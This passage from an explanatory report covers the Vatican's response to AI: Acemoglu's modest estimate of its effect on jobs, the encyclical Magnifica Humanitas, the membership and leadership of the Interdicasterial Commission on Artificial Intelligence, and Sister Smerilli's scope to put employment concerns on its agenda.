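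Acemoglu expects a modest economic effect. In June he told Fortune (2026) that firms would profitably automate only about 5 per cent of tasks in the near term, raising GDP by 1 or 1.5 per cent. Even so, the people affected can lose a lot. If a firm replaces a clerk who earns €40,000 a year with software that costs €38,000 a year, it saves €2,000 while the clerk loses the full €40,000.

The evidence so far therefore supports Leo's worry about young people and the quality of work more than it supports a forecast of mass unemployment. The payroll records cover only the United States, so they can't confirm or rule out Acemoglu's fear about poorer countries.

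### The AI Commission and Smerilli's role

Leo approved a commission to follow up these questions shortly before he published the encyclical. He did so at an audience with Czerny, then Prefect of the Dicastery, on 3 May, according to the Holy See Press Office's *Rescriptum ex Audientia Sanctissimi* (2026). The rescript, a written record of the Pope's decision, is dated 12 May, and the Vatican released it on 16 May. Vatican law provides for such commissions when a matter concerns several dicasteries and needs "mutual and frequent consultation", according to Detroit Catholic's *Pope approves creation of interdicasterial commission on AI*.

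The Interdicasterial Commission on Artificial Intelligence has seven member bodies. Four are the Dicasteries for Promoting Integral Human Development, the Doctrine of the Faith, Culture and Education, and Communication. The other three are the Pontifical Academies for Life, of Sciences and of Social Sciences. The Secretariat of State, the Secretariat for the Economy and the Governorate, which runs Vatican City, send observers. Smerilli's Dicastery coordinates the Commission for its first year, helping members share information about their AI projects and about policies on AI within the Holy See.

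The commission's members first met in Rome on 17 June 2026. The Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development's *The Interdicasterial Commission on Artificial Intelligence Meets for the First Time* (2026) lists the proposed first steps as a survey of existing initiatives, a list of themes and work on guidelines for using AI inside the Holy See. Czerny spoke about the speed of AI's development, human dignity, the Church's dialogue with technology companies and the response to the encyclical. Employment is not among the priorities.

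Smerilli was still Secretary at that point. The Dicastery announced her appointment as Prefect on 30 June, and she took office on 1 September, but Czerny continued to lead the Commission. Catholic Culture's *Cardinal Czerny warns of ‘new forms of slavery’ in AI age* calls him its president on 25 November. InfoVaticana's *Czerny, sobre la comisión vaticana de IA* (2026) calls him its coordinator in December, though it also mistakenly gives him Smerilli's title of Prefect.

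Smerilli heads the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development, which is responsible for coordinating the Commission. According to the Dicastery's page *Pope Leo XIV*, updated after she took over as Prefect, she "has entrusted the mandate for coordinating the Commission" to her predecessor, Czerny, who had led its work from the start.

This leaves her some influence, since her Dicastery has a seat on the Commission and she can presumably decide what its representatives propose. According to InfoVaticana, Czerny told Rome Reports that the Commission meets about once a month and is "just getting started", and that he hopes to offer guidelines to local churches as well as to the Vatican. Smerilli could press for the guidelines to include a section on employment, with a rule, for instance, that a diocese consult its office staff before it buys software to do part of their work. Such a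 rule would apply her principle about marginalised people to the Church's own employees. But the other six members would have to agree, and the Secretariat for the Economy, which oversees Vatican budgets and personnel, attends only as an observer.

Outside the Commission, her Dicastery helps to spread the encyclical. It has published a short presentation of the text and made available a pastoral proposal that the Sisters of Mercy direct readers to. She can influence which parts of the text people discuss through bishops and local churches. For example, a parish in a town where a call centre is closing might start with the paragraphs on work.

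Leo issued *Magnifica Humanitas* in his own name while Smerilli was the Dicastery's second-in-command. Even if she advised on a draft, the published text would not show which sentences she suggested or which she would have changed. A Prefect has a duty to promote the Pope's teaching, whether or not she would have given each part the same weight. The encyclical is good evidence of the policy she now serves, but her opinion of a robot tax, or of the industry's aim of automating human work, has to be judged from her own statements.
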